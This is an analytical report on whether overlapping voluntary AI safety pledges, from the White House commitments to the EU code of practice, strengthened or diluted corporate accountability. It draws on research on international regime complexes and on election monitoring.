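# Did overlapping voluntary AI pledges strengthen or dilute accountability?

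## Which pledges overlapped, and what would it mean to hold a company to them?

Voluntary AI pledges are public safety promises that developers of advanced AI systems make at the request of governments and international bodies. The White House obtained the first major set in July 2023. Within two years, Canada, the United Kingdom (twice, the second time with South Korea), the G7 group of industrial democracies and the European Union followed with their own. Many of the same companies were involved, and much of the content was the same, including testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, protecting it from theft, and telling the public what it can and cannot do. Repeating a promise to several bodies might make a company easier to hold to it, because more of them expect it to comply, or harder, because each may assume that another is checking.

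A *pledge* here means a published commitment by companies that a government or international body has brokered and that has no legal force. A *signatory* is a company that has publicly accepted a pledge, whether or not it signed anything. Pledges are a form of what lawyers call *soft law*, meaning rules that the parties have agreed in writing but that nobody can enforce as law. Soft law can be quite exacting, but breaking it carries no legal penalty, so accountability depends heavily on whether anyone notices a breach and can impose other consequences.

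### How the pledges came about

The first round of pledges came on 21 July 2023, when President Biden brought seven developers to the White House, as recorded in AGORA's archive copy of the announcement, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight promises and describes them as only a first step towards binding obligations. The companies intended the promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Eight more firms joined in September, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments "an important bridge to government action". Apple was the last to join, in the summer of 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration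 Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

Canada's industry minister launched a national voluntary code two weeks after the September round. The Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne launches voluntary code of conduct* (2023) likewise presented the code as a bridge to an AI bill then before Parliament. The code itself lists the measures and signatories (Government of Canada, 2023).

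Before the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, the British government sought disclosure more than promises. Its Technology Secretary asked companies for their policies in nine areas of safety, and six provided them, according to LBC's *ChatGPT maker among AI firms to publish safety policies in transparency push* (2023). Officials also published a paper of suggested practices, which nobody was required to enact, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. One suggestion was "responsible capability scaling", which Electronic Specifier's *Leading AI companies publish safety policies* describes as a developer stating in advance which risks it will monitor and who should be told about them. The Bletchley policies are a borderline case of a pledge, since the six companies described their own practices and did not agree to a common text. They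 belong with the other pledges because outsiders can quote a published policy back to the company, and because the idea became a promise at the next summit.

Days later, the G7 issued its *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which called on developers to take eleven actions while the seven governments worked on more lasting rules. The code has no signing procedure. Outsiders could see who was taking part only in 2025, when the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, opened a reporting scheme for the code. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* announced the first reports.

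At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies pledged to publish a *safety framework*, meaning a company's own policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is the official page, and AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. The last pledge was the EU code for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform many different tasks. Signing is voluntary, but the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains that adhering to the code is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, which is binding law.

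| Pledge | Broker | Date | Who accepted | Chief content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | White House | 21 July 2023; 12 September 2023; 26 July 2024 | First Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI; then Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI; then Apple | Test models for dangerous uses; guard unreleased models; share information on risks; label AI-made images and sound; publish reports on major releases |
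| Canada's code | Government of Canada | 27 September 2023 | 46 organisations, including Cohere, IBM, Salesforce and Scale AI; none of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft or OpenAI | Manage risk; test for bias; describe training data; keep a database of incidents; for public systems, third-party audits before release |
| Company policies for Bletchley | UK government | Published by 27 October 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Publish the company's own safety policies in nine areas |
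| Hiroshima code | G7, under Japan's presidency | 30 October 2023 | No signing round; 19 organisations reported first, in 2025, among them Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI | Eleven actions, from risk testing and security to technical standards and protection of personal data |
| Seoul commitments | UK and South Korea (UK government) | 21 May 2024 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu; others by February 2025 | Publish a safety framework with risk thresholds; hold back a model whose risks cannot be kept below them |
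| EU code of practice | European Commission; independent experts drafted it | 10 July 2025 | 21 companies in full as of September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI; xAI for the safety chapter only | Document models; respect copyright; manage systemic risks of the most advanced models |

The lists of signatories change over time, though a table makes them look fixed. In April 2026 the European Commission's page listed 28 full signatories. By September eight of those were no longer listed and one new name had been added. None of the eight is a major developer, so the change matters little, but anyone checking whom a pledge covers needs to know the date of the list.

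### How much of the content is the same

The clearest overlap is in one paragraph of the Seoul text, which commits the companies to current best practices and then lists all eight White House promises in their original order, from red-teaming (having people attack a model to find out what harm it can do) to using AI to address the world's greatest challenges. Nine of the sixteen first signatories had already made those promises in Washington. They were new for the other seven, including Samsung, Mistral and Zhipu, so the paragraph also extended an American list to companies in Korea, France, China and the Gulf.

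The G7 drafters also stayed close to the White House wording. Both texts direct testers to consider how a system might "lower barriers to entry" for weapons development, and both mention that models might copy themselves. Both also say that hidden labels in AI-made content should identify the service or model that produced it but need not identify the user.

Each later text, however, added commitments of its own. Canada's added audits, an incident database and monitoring of systems after release. The G7 code also includes such monitoring, and it added safeguards for intellectual property, including copyrighted material. The largest addition came in Seoul, where companies agreed to set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, to explain how they chose them, and in extreme cases not to develop or deploy a model at all.

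The texts also cover different models. Where the July 2023 commitments mention particular models, they apply only to those more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the September version instead used the most advanced model of the company making the promise as the comparison. The Seoul definition covers models that match or exceed the best existing systems. A new model that equalled the leaders would therefore fall under the Seoul commitments but not the July ones, while a modest chatbot for the general public might fall under neither but still be covered by Canada's code.

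Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, took part in five of the six pledges in the table, all except Bletchley. It joined the second White House round on 12 September 2023. Fifteen days later its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, welcomed Canada's code at the launch, and Cohere is listed as a signatory. It was among the sixteen companies in the Seoul pledge, and it published its safety framework in February 2025 (Cohere, 2025). It has also signed the EU code. When the OECD relaunched its reporting scheme for the G7 code in May 2026, Cohere was one of more than fifty organisations that had promised a report, according to the OECD (2026). The OECD published Cohere's report on 2 October 2026.

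Suppose, purely as an illustration, that Cohere released a new model without any testing by outsiders. A critic could quote the White House promise of external red-teaming, the same promise in the Seoul text, the G7 provision on independent external testing and the Canadian measure on third-party audits. Cohere could have a separate answer to each:

- The White House text does not apply, because the model is no more powerful than its predecessor.
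- The Seoul text does not apply either, because the model is not at the frontier.
- The G7 text leaves room for judgement about which methods suit the risk.
- Canada's audit measure covers only systems available for public use, and this one is for business customers.

Signing more pledges gives a company more ways to avoid being held to account. On the other hand, a critic needs only one of the four pledges to apply, and a company that had signed just one would need only one excuse to get out of it.

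Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, keeps a public page on its voluntary commitments, where it reports "considerable overlap in their core requirements" and tags each of its practices with the pledges it serves. Publishing reports on its models, for example, counts towards the G7 code, the Seoul commitments and a separate Seoul business pledge. The tags make the pledges easier to check, but an earlier version of the page, dated November 2024, lists the 2023 White House commitments among eight that Anthropic had accepted and doesn't tag any practice with them. Perhaps this is because the Seoul text already contains the White House list, so a Seoul tag covers both, but a reader checking the White House commitments would have to know that first.

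### What accountability requires

The word "accountable" appears throughout these documents, often in a weak sense. The second of the three Seoul outcomes is that organisations "are accountable" for developing and deploying their models safely. Under that heading, the companies promise to follow the rest of the text, maintain internal governance frameworks, and assign staff and resources to the work. These are sensible measures, but they don't give anyone outside the company the right to ask questions.

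Political scientists use the word more strictly. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defined it as a relationship: one party has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to another, the other can put questions and pass judgement, and the first may face consequences. Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane, in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (2005), put more weight on the standard. For them some actors have a right to hold others to a set of standards, to judge whether they have met them, and to impose sanctions if they have not; to do this they need information. Taken together, the two accounts yield four parts:

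1. **A known standard.** Both sides can tell in advance what the company is supposed to do.
2. **Information about conduct.** Somebody other than the company can find out what it did.
3. **An account-holder.** A particular person or body is entitled to demand an explanation.
4. **A consequence.** A bad answer, or none, can cost the company something.

Bovens argues that publishing information does not by itself make anyone accountable, because there may be nobody whose job is to read it and respond. He also argues that consequences must be possible but need not occur, and that they can be bad publicity rather than a fine. Grant and Keohane listed seven ways of holding the powerful to account: hierarchical, supervisory, fiscal, legal, market, peer and reputational. A bare promise provides none of the authority that the first four need, which leaves pressure from customers and investors, other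 companies in the industry, and public opinion.

The sixth White House commitment shows how the test works. Under it, companies publish a report for every significant new model within scope, covering the safety evaluations they ran, the model's limitations and the results of adversarial testing. This sets a standard, though a company may have its own idea of "significant", and the report itself provides the information. Wang and colleagues observe that this is the only one of the eight commitments under which companies agreed to make such material public. For the others, outsiders depend on what a company chooses to disclose, and it is not always clear what would count as keeping the commitment. Because the text gave no way of deciding whether a company had done enough, Wang and colleagues had to break the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators before they could judge the companies.

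The third and fourth parts are missing. The administration promised to "continue to remind" the companies of their responsibilities, but it created no way to monitor them and set no penalty. A second pledge could improve on this by naming someone to question the companies, or by making a vague promise specific. Repeating the promise helps much less, although it may give another government a reason to take an interest.

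### Two views of several pledges

On one view, the pledges reinforced each other. Each new text could fill a gap in the last, bring in companies from other countries, and increase the number of people who might object to a breach. Some participants saw it this way from the start. Inflection AI was one of the first seven White House signatories, and its statement *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* presented the code as building on the July promises and extending them beyond the United States in one set of international standards. The White House similarly described its September round as complementing the G7 process and the British summit. In a Seoul summit declaration posted by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the participating governments backed work on the G7 code and took note of the new Seoul commitments in the same paragraph.

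The opposing view is that the pledges diluted each other. A company offered several pledges can choose the one that suits it best, which scholars call forum shopping. It can also accept them all and keep only some of the commitments (selective compliance). The bodies behind the pledges may each leave the checking to the others, so none is clearly at fault if nobody checks (diffuse responsibility). Researchers in international relations have studied both possibilities for years in other fields. They call these arrangements regime complexes, meaning sets of partly overlapping institutions that govern one issue with no agreed ranking among them.

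Both views are about the number of pledges, but most of the familiar complaints about AI pledges would apply even if the White House commitments had been the only one ever made. Wang and colleagues give a fair list of these complaints. Voluntary measures carry no penalties, so a company may stay out, do only part of what it promised, or act in ways that no one can verify, and a public promise can create the illusion of action where nothing has changed. These may be good reasons to want a law, but they don't show that six pledges were worse than one. Similarly, if a company wrote its first safety framework because of the Seoul commitments, that shows they had an effect, but not whether the five other pledges helped, got in the way or made no difference.

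Judging the overlap means comparing several pledges with one, and part of the disagreement is over which one. Almost any addition looks like a gain over the White House text alone, which had a narrow scope and no monitor. Somebody who worries about dilution may instead be imagining a single international pledge that received all the effort governments spread over six, perhaps with a secretariat to check it. No such pledge existed, so nobody can say how companies would have behaved under it. That makes the White House text easier to defend as a baseline, though the hypothetical pledge may be closer to the choice governments had.

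Even the first is hard to observe. The White House commitments were the only pledge in the table for less than ten weeks, and by the end of October 2023 there were four, so there is very little time before the overlap to compare with the time after it. The remaining evidence is indirect. One can compare firms that accepted many pledges with firms that accepted few, though companies already inclined to act well may sign more (a selection effect). One can also check whether companies keep a promise better when it recurs in several texts, or study older industries where voluntary codes accumulated in the same way.

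How pledges compare with law is a separate question from how they overlap, but since 2025 the two have become harder to separate in practice. Anthropic now publishes two safety documents: a voluntary policy, which dates from September 2023, and a December 2025 document that exists to comply with SB 53, a California law on frontier AI developers, and with other regulations. When a company publishes the second kind of document, it may be doing so because of the statute, regardless of how many earlier pledges included the same commitment.

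## What does research on overlapping international rules predict?

The term *regime complex* goes back to a 2004 article by Kal Raustiala and David Victor on plant genetic resources, such as seeds. In this literature, a regime is the body of rules and procedures that states expect one another to follow on some subject. Raustiala and Victor found several regimes covering the same resources, often with competing or contradictory rules. In *The Politics of International Regime Complexity* (2009), Alter and Meunier found the same pattern across international politics. Domestic law can be just as complicated, but a court or legislature can usually decide which rule prevails, while often no one can decide between the rules of different international bodies.

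The AI pledges also fit this pattern, but we cannot tell from that whether the overlap helps. Alter and Meunier asked specialists in trade, refugees, election monitoring and other fields to imagine what would have happened without the overlapping institutions. The specialists concluded that overlap had strengthened cooperation in some cases and produced rivalry and waste in others.

### How overlap changes behaviour

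Alter and Meunier describe five ways overlap affects behaviour, beginning with implementation. An agreement's meaning often changes after the signing, because the officials who carry it out have different priorities from the diplomats who negotiated it. Overlap makes this easier because the obligation becomes less clear when several texts cover the same conduct and none outranks the others. If the parties want the same thing, their lawyers resolve the ambiguity by writing a clarification. Otherwise, some parties block the clarification, and each keeps the reading it prefers.

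The legal scholar Laurence Helfer argues that the more numerous and contradictory the rules, the harder it is to show that a state has broken them. His example appears in *The Politics of International Regime Complexity Symposium* (2007), a set of working papers collected by Alter, Meunier and colleagues. In 2000 the Andean Community, a group of South American states, restricted patents on products derived from its members' biological material. The restrictions may have conflicted with TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property. The Andean states presented them as a good-faith attempt to reconcile TRIPS with the international convention on biodiversity, and when Helfer wrote, no state had challenged them at the WTO. By the same reasoning, it is harder to show that an AI company has broken a testing promise when it has made several, each with its own scope.

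A second pathway is what Alter and Meunier call chessboard politics, in which a move in one institution changes the position in others. They distinguish three strategies:

- *Forum shopping* means choosing the venue most likely to give a favourable decision on a particular matter.
- *Regime shifting* means taking an issue to other institutions in the hope of eventually changing the whole system of rules.
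- *Strategic inconsistency* means deliberately creating a contradictory rule elsewhere, so as to have more choice about which rule to follow.

An AI company would be using strategic inconsistency if it helped write a looser standard, perhaps through an industry association, and then cited that standard against a stricter one. Forum shopping gets the most scholarly attention, but Alter and Meunier warn that it may not be the most common result of overlap. One of their contributors, Christina Davis, suspects that real opportunities to shop are rarer than the literature suggests.

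Alter and Meunier argue that overlap between international institutions can weaken or strengthen accountability, through what they call feedback effects. Overlap blurs which institution has authority, so it becomes harder to know whom to hold accountable. It also gives more people access to some forum, which can increase accountability. In the case of AI pledges, if a company releases a model without the tests it promised, everyone knows which company did so, but overlap may obscure who should have noticed and objected.

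That confusion can arise even when organizations are diligent. Alter and Meunier cite R. Charli Carpenter's finding that campaign groups can neglect an important cause because it overlaps with the work of too many of them. No single group can make the cause its own, so none gains much by taking it up. A government or institute may likewise see little to gain from checking a promise that five other bodies have also obtained.

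Competition between institutions, another feedback effect, can bring in more resources and encourage experiments, but it can also lead to duplication. Stephanie Hofmann found that the European Union's security policy largely copied NATO, because NATO was what most of the Europeans involved knew. Reputation may also have mixed effects. Davis argues that breaking one agreement hurts a state more when its partners in other agreements are watching. But a state that can get similar benefits elsewhere loses less by leaving.

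The two remaining pathways concern the people involved. Nobody can follow every rule in a dense system, so officials rely on rules of thumb and advice from lawyers, experts and campaign groups. The same few specialists also tend to meet in different forums. Familiarity can build trust and make a good reputation more valuable, but a small group may also stop paying attention to what happens outside it.

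### Who gains from complexity?

Daniel Drezner, in the closing paper of the collection by Alter and colleagues, argues that complexity favours the powerful. He starts from the usual explanation of why international institutions matter. A clear common rule gives states a *focal point*, a solution that each expects the others to settle on. It also makes breaches easy to see, so a state that breaks the rule damages its reputation. Drezner argues that adding rules weakens these effects in three ways. Focal points work because they are rare, and every new text creates another candidate. Conflicting mandates weaken everyone's sense of obligation. Finally, compliance takes more resources, since somebody has to work out what all the texts require.

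Strong states cope better with each of these problems. They have the lawyers and technical staff to interpret the texts, and the means to create institutions and to monitor and punish other states. Drezner argues that adding more rules can eventually return international politics to the contest of power that rules were supposed to restrain.

Helfer's main case supports the opposite conclusion. Developing countries had accepted TRIPS, whose drafting a small group of rich economies had dominated, as a condition of joining the WTO. After 1994 they took their objections to health, food and biodiversity bodies, which had more favorable mandates and were more open to campaign groups. The rich countries either stayed away or sent officials from other ministries. The developing countries tested their proposals in these bodies and obtained supporting rules and recommendations.

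Then they took the results back to the WTO, where they could now present reform as a way to reconcile the WTO's rules with standards that other international bodies had endorsed, rather than as an attempt to escape a treaty they had signed. In 2001 a coalition of more than fifty developing states and their allies won the Doha Declaration, which stated that TRIPS should support access to medicines for all. WTO members later expanded the treaty's provisions on making patented drugs without the owner's consent in health emergencies.

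Drezner thinks this victory was short-lived. The United States made the declaration harder to implement and wrote stricter patent rules into bilateral trade deals, and in 2006 the charity Oxfam concluded that little had changed. Helfer also describes those deals, so the two scholars disagree mainly about what counts as success. Helfer shows that weaker states changed the rules, while Drezner asks whether patients got cheaper drugs. Accountability requires both a better standard and somebody able to act on it.

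For AI pledges, the powerful actors would include companies with large legal and policy departments. Alter and Meunier list rich states, firms that can afford expensive lawyers and the best-organised activists among the likely winners from complexity. Smaller governments, researchers and campaign groups would resemble Helfer's developing countries. Those countries' strategy had two steps, and the second depended on the WTO's power to authorise trade sanctions. Critics of an AI company can take the first step by moving a complaint from one pledge to another, but no pledge has an equivalent power, so the second step is open to them only if they can take the result to a regulator, a court or a large customer.

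Reputation also matters more here than in Drezner's cases, because a company that breaks a pledge faces no legal penalty. Drezner doubts Davis's argument about reputation, citing research that found reputation had weaker effects than scholars had believed. If that is right, several pledges enforced only by reputation would add little accountability beyond what one pledge provides.

### What a good regime complex would need

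The most favourable account of regime complexes comes from climate policy. In *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, Keohane and Victor (2010) accept that a single comprehensive regime would probably be better if it were effective, legitimate and adaptable. But they think such a regime is politically out of reach, so it is a mistake to compare real regime complexes with it. The realistic alternative was something like the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission targets for rich countries.

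They describe several costs of giving one institution a monopoly. Studies suggested that perhaps two-thirds or more of the credits from Kyoto's main scheme for investment in developing countries did not represent real cuts in emissions, but the institution's politics made the scheme very hard to fix. Kazakhstan spent over a decade asking to join the countries with Kyoto targets so that it could trade carbon, but procedural barriers kept it out. A looser arrangement would let different groups of countries adopt different rules and revise them at different speeds. Both would be valuable for AI, where models change much faster than treaties.

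But Keohane and Victor do not think that looseness is enough. Badly connected institutions can block one another, and forum shopping could lead to a race to the bottom. They propose six criteria for judging a regime complex:

- *Coherence*: its parts are compatible and reinforce each other.
- *Accountability*: its parts answer, in Grant and Keohane's sense, to campaign groups and the public as well as to states.
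- *Effectiveness*: it has suitable rules, and members comply with them to a reasonable degree.
- *Determinacy*: people can readily tell what the rules require.
- *Sustainability*: only a large shock could destroy or fundamentally change it.
- *Epistemic quality*: its rules agree with scientific knowledge, its managers are answerable, and it can revise both the rules and the terms of accountability.

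Keohane and Victor give the climate arrangements of 1997 to 2008 low marks on all six criteria. They do not say how to weigh the criteria against one another, which matters because a complex can do well on some and badly on others. Six AI pledges could be coherent, agreeing almost word for word, without giving anyone the right to question a company. A later pledge might also agree with an earlier one in substance but be less determinate, making it harder to tell which models the promise covers.

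An earlier climate proposal, "pledge and review", resembles the AI pledges more closely than Kyoto does. Keohane and Victor report that the idea lost favour after no government worked out how it would work, while the strongest supporters of emission controls preferred fixed targets. Keohane and Victor themselves disagreed about its merits.

### Division of labour and identical benefits

Overlapping institutions are more useful if each does something the others do not. Research on energy and tax policy has found cases where overlap strengthened the particular expertise of bodies such as the OECD, whereas the European officials in Hofmann's study duplicated what NATO already had. A good division of labour for AI pledges might have one body write the tests, another collect company reports and a third question the companies. Each body would also have to defer openly to the others on their tasks.

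Little of this had developed in AI governance generally by the time Johannes Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg coded more than a hundred AI institutions. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) summarizes their findings: the field had no hierarchy, was concentrated in Europe and was only weakly divided by function. Most of those institutions are not pledges, so the finding describes the wider field in which the pledges appeared.

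Pratt's *Race to the Bottom?* (2018) gives a more exact account of when overlap helps. It treats states as customers and institutions as sellers. Each state has a preferred policy *p* on a scale from 0 (lax) to 1 (strict). An institution sets a minimum standard *s* and gives a benefit *b* to each state that meets it. A state below the standard will move up to it if, and only if, the benefit is greater than the burden of moving, which is the distance *s* − *p*.

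In an invented example, a single institution sets its standard at 0.6 and offers a benefit worth 0.2. States above 0.6 already comply, those between 0.4 and 0.6 raise their policies to qualify, and those below 0.4 don't change. Then a second institution offers the same benefit with a standard of 0.1. States between 0.4 and 0.6 can now get the benefit without changing anything, so they no longer raise their policies. Only states below 0.1 still have a reason to improve. If states are spread evenly along the scale, half as many change their policies as before. The strict institution keeps only members that would have met its standard anyway, so even an impressive membership list would not be evidence of its influence.

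The result changes if the strict institution offers a larger benefit than the lax one. Suppose the strict institution's benefit is 0.3 and the lax one's is 0.1, so the average is still 0.2. States between 0.4 and 0.6 now move up to the strict standard, and those below 0.1 move up to the lax one. In total, 50% more states change their policies than under the single institution. According to Pratt, a strict institution might offer more because its members make valuable concessions to one another, as in a trade agreement, or because membership sends a stronger signal to outsiders.

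Pratt tested the idea on development banks, which offer similar loans, and on election observers, whose approval is worth more when their standards are high. He compared states that gained access to a new institution with similar states that did not. Election quality improved in states that gained a new observer body, but a new development bank had no discernible effect on economic regulation. The election result is the stronger evidence, because Pratt's theory predicted either no effect or a negative one for the banks, and a null result would also appear if development banks had little influence on regulation. The two fields also differ in many ways besides the benefits on offer.

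AI pledges mostly offer companies the same benefits, a place on a public list and some credit for taking part. If the public remembers only that a company "has made safety commitments", Pratt's reasoning implies that signing the weakest pledge is enough to earn that credit, and that stricter pledges will attract only companies that already meet them. The EU code is an exception because it is linked to the AI Act.

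Two features of pledges complicate the comparison. A company can accept several of them, and each announcement may bring fresh credit. If so, a lax pledge does not replace a strict one, and the race to the bottom need not happen. More importantly, Pratt's states receive the benefit only when their actual policy meets the standard, whereas a company may receive credit on the day it signs. A strict promise is then no harder to make than a lax one until somebody checks, so the company has little reason to look for the laxest pledge. It can accept every pledge and focus its effort on the parts that outsiders can see. Selective compliance is then the more likely danger, and avoiding it depends on whether the company's later reputation reflects what it did.

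Pratt suggests that strict institutions could lose members to laxer rivals, lower their own standards to compete, or find something distinctive to offer. Another question for the AI record is therefore whether later pledges became more demanding or merely more numerous.

### Would three monitors catch more than one?

Having several monitors protects against the failure of any one of them. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) apply this argument to AI institutions in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* They argue that a single global body might fail badly, whereas a decentralised system would fail to the same degree only if all its parts failed at once. The opposing worry is that each monitor does less because it knows about the others.

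Some illustrative figures show how the two effects combine. If one monitor catches half of all breaches, three equally good monitors working independently catch 87.5%, because a breach escapes only when all three miss it (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%). But if each monitor relaxes because the others exist, and so catches only 15%, all three miss a breach about 61% of the time (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85). Together they then catch about 39%, less than the single monitor's 50%.

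The three monitors together do better than the original monitor did alone as long as each catches more than about 21%. Sharing the task therefore has to make each monitor much worse before the overlap does harm. This is a reason not to assume that three half-hearted monitors must be worse than one good one. The overlap does not help if two of the three never start work, since the system then has only one monitor, which may have relaxed as well.

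The calculation also assumes that the monitors err independently, but if they all read the same company reports, they may all miss the same breaches. If 40% of breaches leave no trace in anything a company publishes, monitors who rely on published material can catch at most 60%, however many of them there are. An additional pledge therefore adds much more to accountability if it gives monitors new information than if it only adds another monitor to read the same reports.

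### Applying the theory to AI companies

Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) described AI governance as an emerging regime complex in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, before most of the pledges existed. They cited a Council of Europe inventory listing 166 AI initiatives launched by international organisations between 2015 and 2021, and 154 by national authorities. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) forecast that several institutions would share the governance of AI, and Geith's *The AI governance regime complex* (2026) still found partly overlapping arrangements.

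Opinions differ on whether this is a problem. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* presents the variety as an advantage and argues that it is too early to consolidate. Cihon and colleagues were more cautious. They thought a central body would have more political weight and cost less to take part in, but could be slow to set up and hard to change. They believed forum shopping could help or hurt. They also noticed that leading AI firms sat on an OECD expert group while apparently giving less priority to UN discussions, and suggested that companies may gain influence by choosing which forums to join. But each additional forum takes time and money that campaign groups may not have.

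Most regime-complex theory is about states, but companies differ from states in ways that change the predictions. One difference is that companies are subject to governments. When states disagree about which treaty prevails, there may be no authority to settle the matter, and the ambiguity can last for decades. A legislature can end an ambiguity between companies' voluntary pledges by passing a law. Companies can operate in several countries, as Tallberg and colleagues point out, so one legislature may not be enough, but the possibility of legislation gives governments power over companies that they lack over one another.

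Companies also have less to gain from choosing among AI pledges than the forum shoppers in the literature, who want something specific, such as a loan, a trade ruling or a favourable verdict on an election. A pledge has no tribunal to issue rulings, so a company gains little from it beyond association with the broker. Companies also can't always choose which pledges to join, because governments decided whom to invite to some of them. AI companies may therefore engage in simple forum shopping less often than the theory suggests, and quietly neglect some promises more often.

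The theory applies more directly to the governments and organisations behind the pledges than to the companies. They can compete for attention, copy one another's work or leave the checking to others, as international bodies do in other fields. They might therefore dilute accountability even if every company behaved as it would have under a single pledge.

Another reason to expect only modest effects is that the governments behind these pledges seem to agree on quite a lot. Alter and Meunier do not think overlap matters much when everyone agrees on the problem and the solution. Guey and colleagues coded fifteen AI instruments by what they emphasise, and found that the G7 process, the Bletchley and Seoul summits and the EU's AI Act all emphasised rights and safety over sovereignty and development. Companies' agreement is less certain because they have to pay for the testing and may lose time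 to competitors, so differences between the texts should matter most for the expensive promises.

### What each view predicts

The two views predict different outcomes that outsiders can observe. Poor compliance in general is not one of these outcomes, because a single pledge could also have produced it.

| Where to look | If the pledges reinforced each other | If they diluted each other |
|---|---|---|
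| Promises that recur in several pledges | Companies keep them better than similar promises that appear only once | Companies keep them no better, and use differences in wording or scope as excuses |
| Which pledges companies accept | Companies change their practices to meet the stricter pledges | Companies prefer the easier pledges, or accept all of them and neglect the costly parts |
| Later texts | New pledges make old promises more precise or cover gaps | New pledges repeat or loosen old promises, and companies cite the looser version |
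| Checking | Brokers divide the work, or several independent monitors examine the same conduct | Each broker leaves the work to others, and important promises go unchecked |
| Pressure from outside | Critics use one pledge to get an answer that another could not give them | Critics struggle to establish which pledge applies and who should respond |
| The cost of a breach | Breaking one pledge damages a company's standing with the other brokers | A company breaks or leaves one pledge and keeps its credit for the rest |

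## What happened in other fields when voluntary rules and monitors multiplied?

Voluntary rules and independent monitors have multiplied in several older fields, with mixed results. Election observation offers the best evidence on monitors, because researchers can compare elections that had one observer group with elections that had several. Carbon accounting and forestry show how rules change when organisations compete to write them. Studies of the UN Global Compact and corporate climate schemes follow companies after they join.

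### Elections with several observers

International observers can enter polling stations and inspect voter registers only if the government holding the election invites them. Several organisations may come, usually working independently, and none can overrule another. In the collection by Alter and Meunier, the political scientist Judith Kelley counted 385 elections between 1975 and 2004 that at least one of eighteen major organisations had observed. About half had one of these organisations, a quarter had two, and the rest had three to seven. The number can be much higher when smaller groups are counted. In Cambodia in 1998, for example, the UN oversaw 34 separate missions.

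After the Cold War, many Western governments wanted the UN to lead monitoring, but other states objected that this would infringe their sovereignty. Regional bodies and campaign groups did the monitoring instead. A single UN monitor would have been comparable to a single strong AI pledge, which never existed either. Kelley thinks a single UN monitor would have avoided many complications, but that governments that distrusted it might have invited no monitors at all.

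Election observers are hard to dismiss when several reach the same conclusion. Most of the organisations watching Ukraine's 2004 presidential election declared it rigged, which increased the pressure for the rerun that changed the government. Observers usually agreed. Kelley found that 56 of 577 missions between 1980 and 2004 did not support another organisation's denunciation of the same election. Of these, 22 endorsed the election and 34 gave an ambiguous verdict.

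Governments could exploit such disagreements. After Zimbabwe's 2002 election, a state-controlled newspaper counted the observer teams, found that 24 of 33 had approved, and argued that the minority should accept the majority's verdict. Governments could also seek a favourable verdict by choosing their observers. In 1992, Kenya's government invited the Commonwealth Secretariat, which it expected to be sympathetic, and refused two American organisations. These are clear examples of forum shopping, but Kelley did not test statistically how common it was or whether it worked.

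Daxecker and Schneider, in *Election Monitoring*, used data on 1,638 rounds of elections between 1980 and 2004 to study which observers governments invited. They classed observers as strict if they had been willing to criticise fraudulent elections, and as lenient if they had rarely or never done so. Governments whose previous election had been fraudulent were more likely to invite a mix of strict and lenient observers. Past fraud did not predict any other combination, which suggests that these governments chose the mix deliberately.

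The evidence that the tactic worked is weaker. Fraud made protests significantly more likely when two or more strict observers were present, but not when a strict and a lenient one were. But the estimated effect of fraud with a mix of observers was almost the same as with one strict observer alone, which was not significant either. Daxecker and Schneider acknowledge that the results support their expectations less strongly than they had hoped. The results are better evidence that strict observers reinforce one another than that a lenient observer cancels out a strict one.

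Morrison, Savun and colleagues (2023), in *Competing Verdicts*, found a larger effect by looking at what observers concluded instead of which ones came. They studied elections in 115 countries that were not liberal democracies. Their model predicted about twelve protests or other contentious events after an election that every observer criticised, but fewer than two when the verdicts conflicted. Because conflicting verdicts might be more common after less fraudulent elections, they also ran an experiment in Turkey that assigned the verdicts at random. People who saw competing verdicts thought better of the election, and were less willing to support protests, than people who saw only criticism. Protest is an imperfect measure of accountability, since some of it is violent, but it is one of the few ways voters can punish a government that has cheated.

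The effect of a lenient observer's praise also depends on the audience. Özkaraca and Pratt (2026), in *Blaming the Refs*, asked roughly 1,000 Kenyans to judge an imaginary disputed election in their country. A critical report lowered their opinion of the election, and praise from a lenient observer did not restore it. The same praise partly restored confidence among about 200 current and former US foreign policy officials. Özkaraca and Pratt had expected the two groups to respond differently because citizens know their country's politics firsthand, while foreign officials depend on reports. This reasoning does not explain why Turkish respondents were easier to sway than Kenyan ones.

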